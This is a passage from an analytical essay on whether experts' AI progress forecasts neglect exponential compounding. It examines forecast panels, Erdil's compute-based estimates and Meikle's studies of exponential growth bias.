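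The median forecast of 75% for the end of 2030 also implies a slowdown. At two percentage points a month, the score would have risen from 29% to 75% by the middle of 2027. Experts who ignored compounding would therefore have predicted faster progress than the median expert did.

On some other questions, experts expected growth to compound. In physics, materials science and medicine, the share of papers that involved AI roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022, to about 3%. Tripling every four years would bring it to 27% by 2030, whereas adding two percentage points every four years would bring it to only 7%. The median expert expected roughly 30%.

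Self-driving taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the number of their trips was at least doubling each year. Six doublings would bring the share to 17.3% by 2030, while adding 0.27 points a year would bring it to 1.9%. The median forecasts were 20% from experts, 12% from the public and 8% from superforecasters. None of these is close to the 1.9% that ignores compounding, though some people may have picked a plausible number without using a growth rate.

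In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes how he answered this question. He started from yearly doubling, then considered how regulation, manufacturing or a serious accident might slow it down. His forecasts, 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, are what steady doubling gives. He pointed out that one year without growth would make a big difference. It would cut his 2030 forecast to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's. A forecaster who expects one such year can therefore give a much lower forecast without any error in compounding.

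Mayland also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. He gave only a 2% chance by 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but the question required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so his forecast is likely to prove right. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Most experts who gave low probabilities did not mention that statement, so some may not have known about it.

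One expert who expected AI to have a very large overall impact by 2040 complained that "People fundamentally don't think in exponentials". Another replied in effect that natural growth, such as that of bacteria, eventually levels off. Experts who expected slow progress over the next few years mentioned shortages of energy and training data, and the need for a new kind of AI system. These experts may be wrong about AI, but they disagreed about how long growth would last rather than overlooking how it compounds.

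Experts in different fields also made similar forecasts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 7.8% of comparisons, about what chance would produce. If neglect of compounding were a major cause of low forecasts, one might expect the more mathematical groups to predict faster progress. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because the groups differ in more than mathematical training.

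### Whether to extrapolate at all

Even a perfect extrapolation can miss abilities that AI does not yet have. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that past trends are often the best guide to tasks that AI already does at a basic level. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, or does very badly, which have no useful trend to extend. A 2016 table of important AI abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

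One of Erdil's examples looks more like neglect of compounding. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that the rest would take a century or more. Suppose the field had covered 10% of the distance. At a constant pace, the other 90% would take 180 years. If each 20-year period brought twice as much progress as the one before, the other 90% would take less than 50 years. Whether Hanson's method was a mistake depends on whether progress was speeding up, which he could not tell from the experts' answers.

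For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil suggests starting from what the human brain needs. He estimates that developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but not its learning algorithm. He assumes that finding an equally good algorithm could take anywhere from about 10³⁰ operations, an upper limit for the computing people have used so far, to 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution, with every tenfold step equally likely. If the total computing people have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

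This method does not rely on AI's present abilities, but its result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, the same growth would give a 30% chance before any adjustment.

Some critics raise a different objection to extrapolation, arguing that an exponential curve fitted to past data is incomplete as a model unless the forecaster can explain why growth should continue and what might end it. Defenders reply that approximations can be useful before anyone knows where they fail. For example, an engineer can treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch, as long as the stretch is small. Both positions are compatible with a forecast for the next year or two, but the case for extending a trend much further is weaker without some explanation of its cause.

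A causal explanation does not guarantee a better forecast, though. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains why analysts expected slower progress after the first reasoning models. More than two thirds of those models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and developers could not keep increasing thinking time at that rate without many more chips. But progress on the main measures of AI ability sped up instead.

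### Limits of self-report

Neglect of compounding is hard to find in written explanations because people who make the mistake do not know they are making it. A respondent who says only that they extended the trend may have added a fixed amount each period or multiplied by a fixed factor. On RE-Bench, some people who said they had used past rates of improvement reached different forecasts, and Epoch AI could not always tell what data they had used. Experts' explanations for the panel averaged only 92 words, which leaves little room for calculations.

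People may also choose a number first and find reasons for it afterwards. Those who explain an error after learning the outcome can easily settle on a cause that fits it, or one that makes them look good. People can also reach similar forecasts through very different reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute found that even forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about why. Stated reasons are therefore better evidence that someone considered a slowdown, or used a particular starting figure, than that they compounded correctly.

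### The missing direct test

A direct test would measure how well individual forecasters handle compounding and compare this with their AI forecasts. No published study appears to have done so. The closest is a dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which studied members of the American public recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk.

Meikle asked 455 people to estimate without a calculator what $1 would become at various growth rates. When the money doubled every year, 92% underestimated its value after 20 years. In another study, 213 people estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks, some of which it had already done. The median participant expected AI to beat a professional poker player in 2020, although it had done so in 2017. Meikle attributes such errors to exponential growth bias, but participants may simply not have heard that AI had already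 done these tasks.

He also expected the public to predict later dates than AI experts had given in earlier surveys. The public's dates were no later.

| Milestone, 50% chance by | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to do most human professions | 2040 | 2045 |
| AI passes an hour-long Turing test | 2030 | 2040 |

The public probably has at least as much exponential growth bias as AI experts, so these results are evidence against the bias being the main influence on such dates. Different people answered the questions about money and the questions about AI, so the data cannot show whether those who underestimated growth most also gave the latest dates.

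Another of Meikle's studies tested whether people reject unwelcome conclusions even after someone else has done the compounding. About 800 participants estimated how intelligent computers were, relative to either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years ahead. Average agreement with this projection, on a seven-point scale, was 4.29 for the human comparison and 4.54 for the chimpanzee comparison. The difference is small, but participants saw the result, so failure to calculate cannot explain it. An expert who dislikes the idea of AI surpassing people might reject a correct projection in the same way.

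Meikle and Bonner later published related work in a journal as *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* describes two experiments with several hundred Americans, who again were not professional forecasters. It also quotes Meikle saying that a penny doubled 64 times is more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much, so even people who study the bias can make large errors when they don't check the calculation.

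Without a direct test, nobody can say how much of the error in AI forecasts comes from neglect of compounding. The Forecasting Research Institute could run one fairly cheaply by giving its panel a short set of paid questions like Levy and Tasoff's. If all 339 experts answered, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 between their accuracy on those questions and their AI forecasts. If nearly all the experts compounded correctly, their scores would vary too little to reveal a correlation, but that result would rule out the bias as a major cause of their low forecasts. The institute would need to record whether people used a calculator, since an expert might compound correctly on a test and still rely on intuition in a monthly survey.
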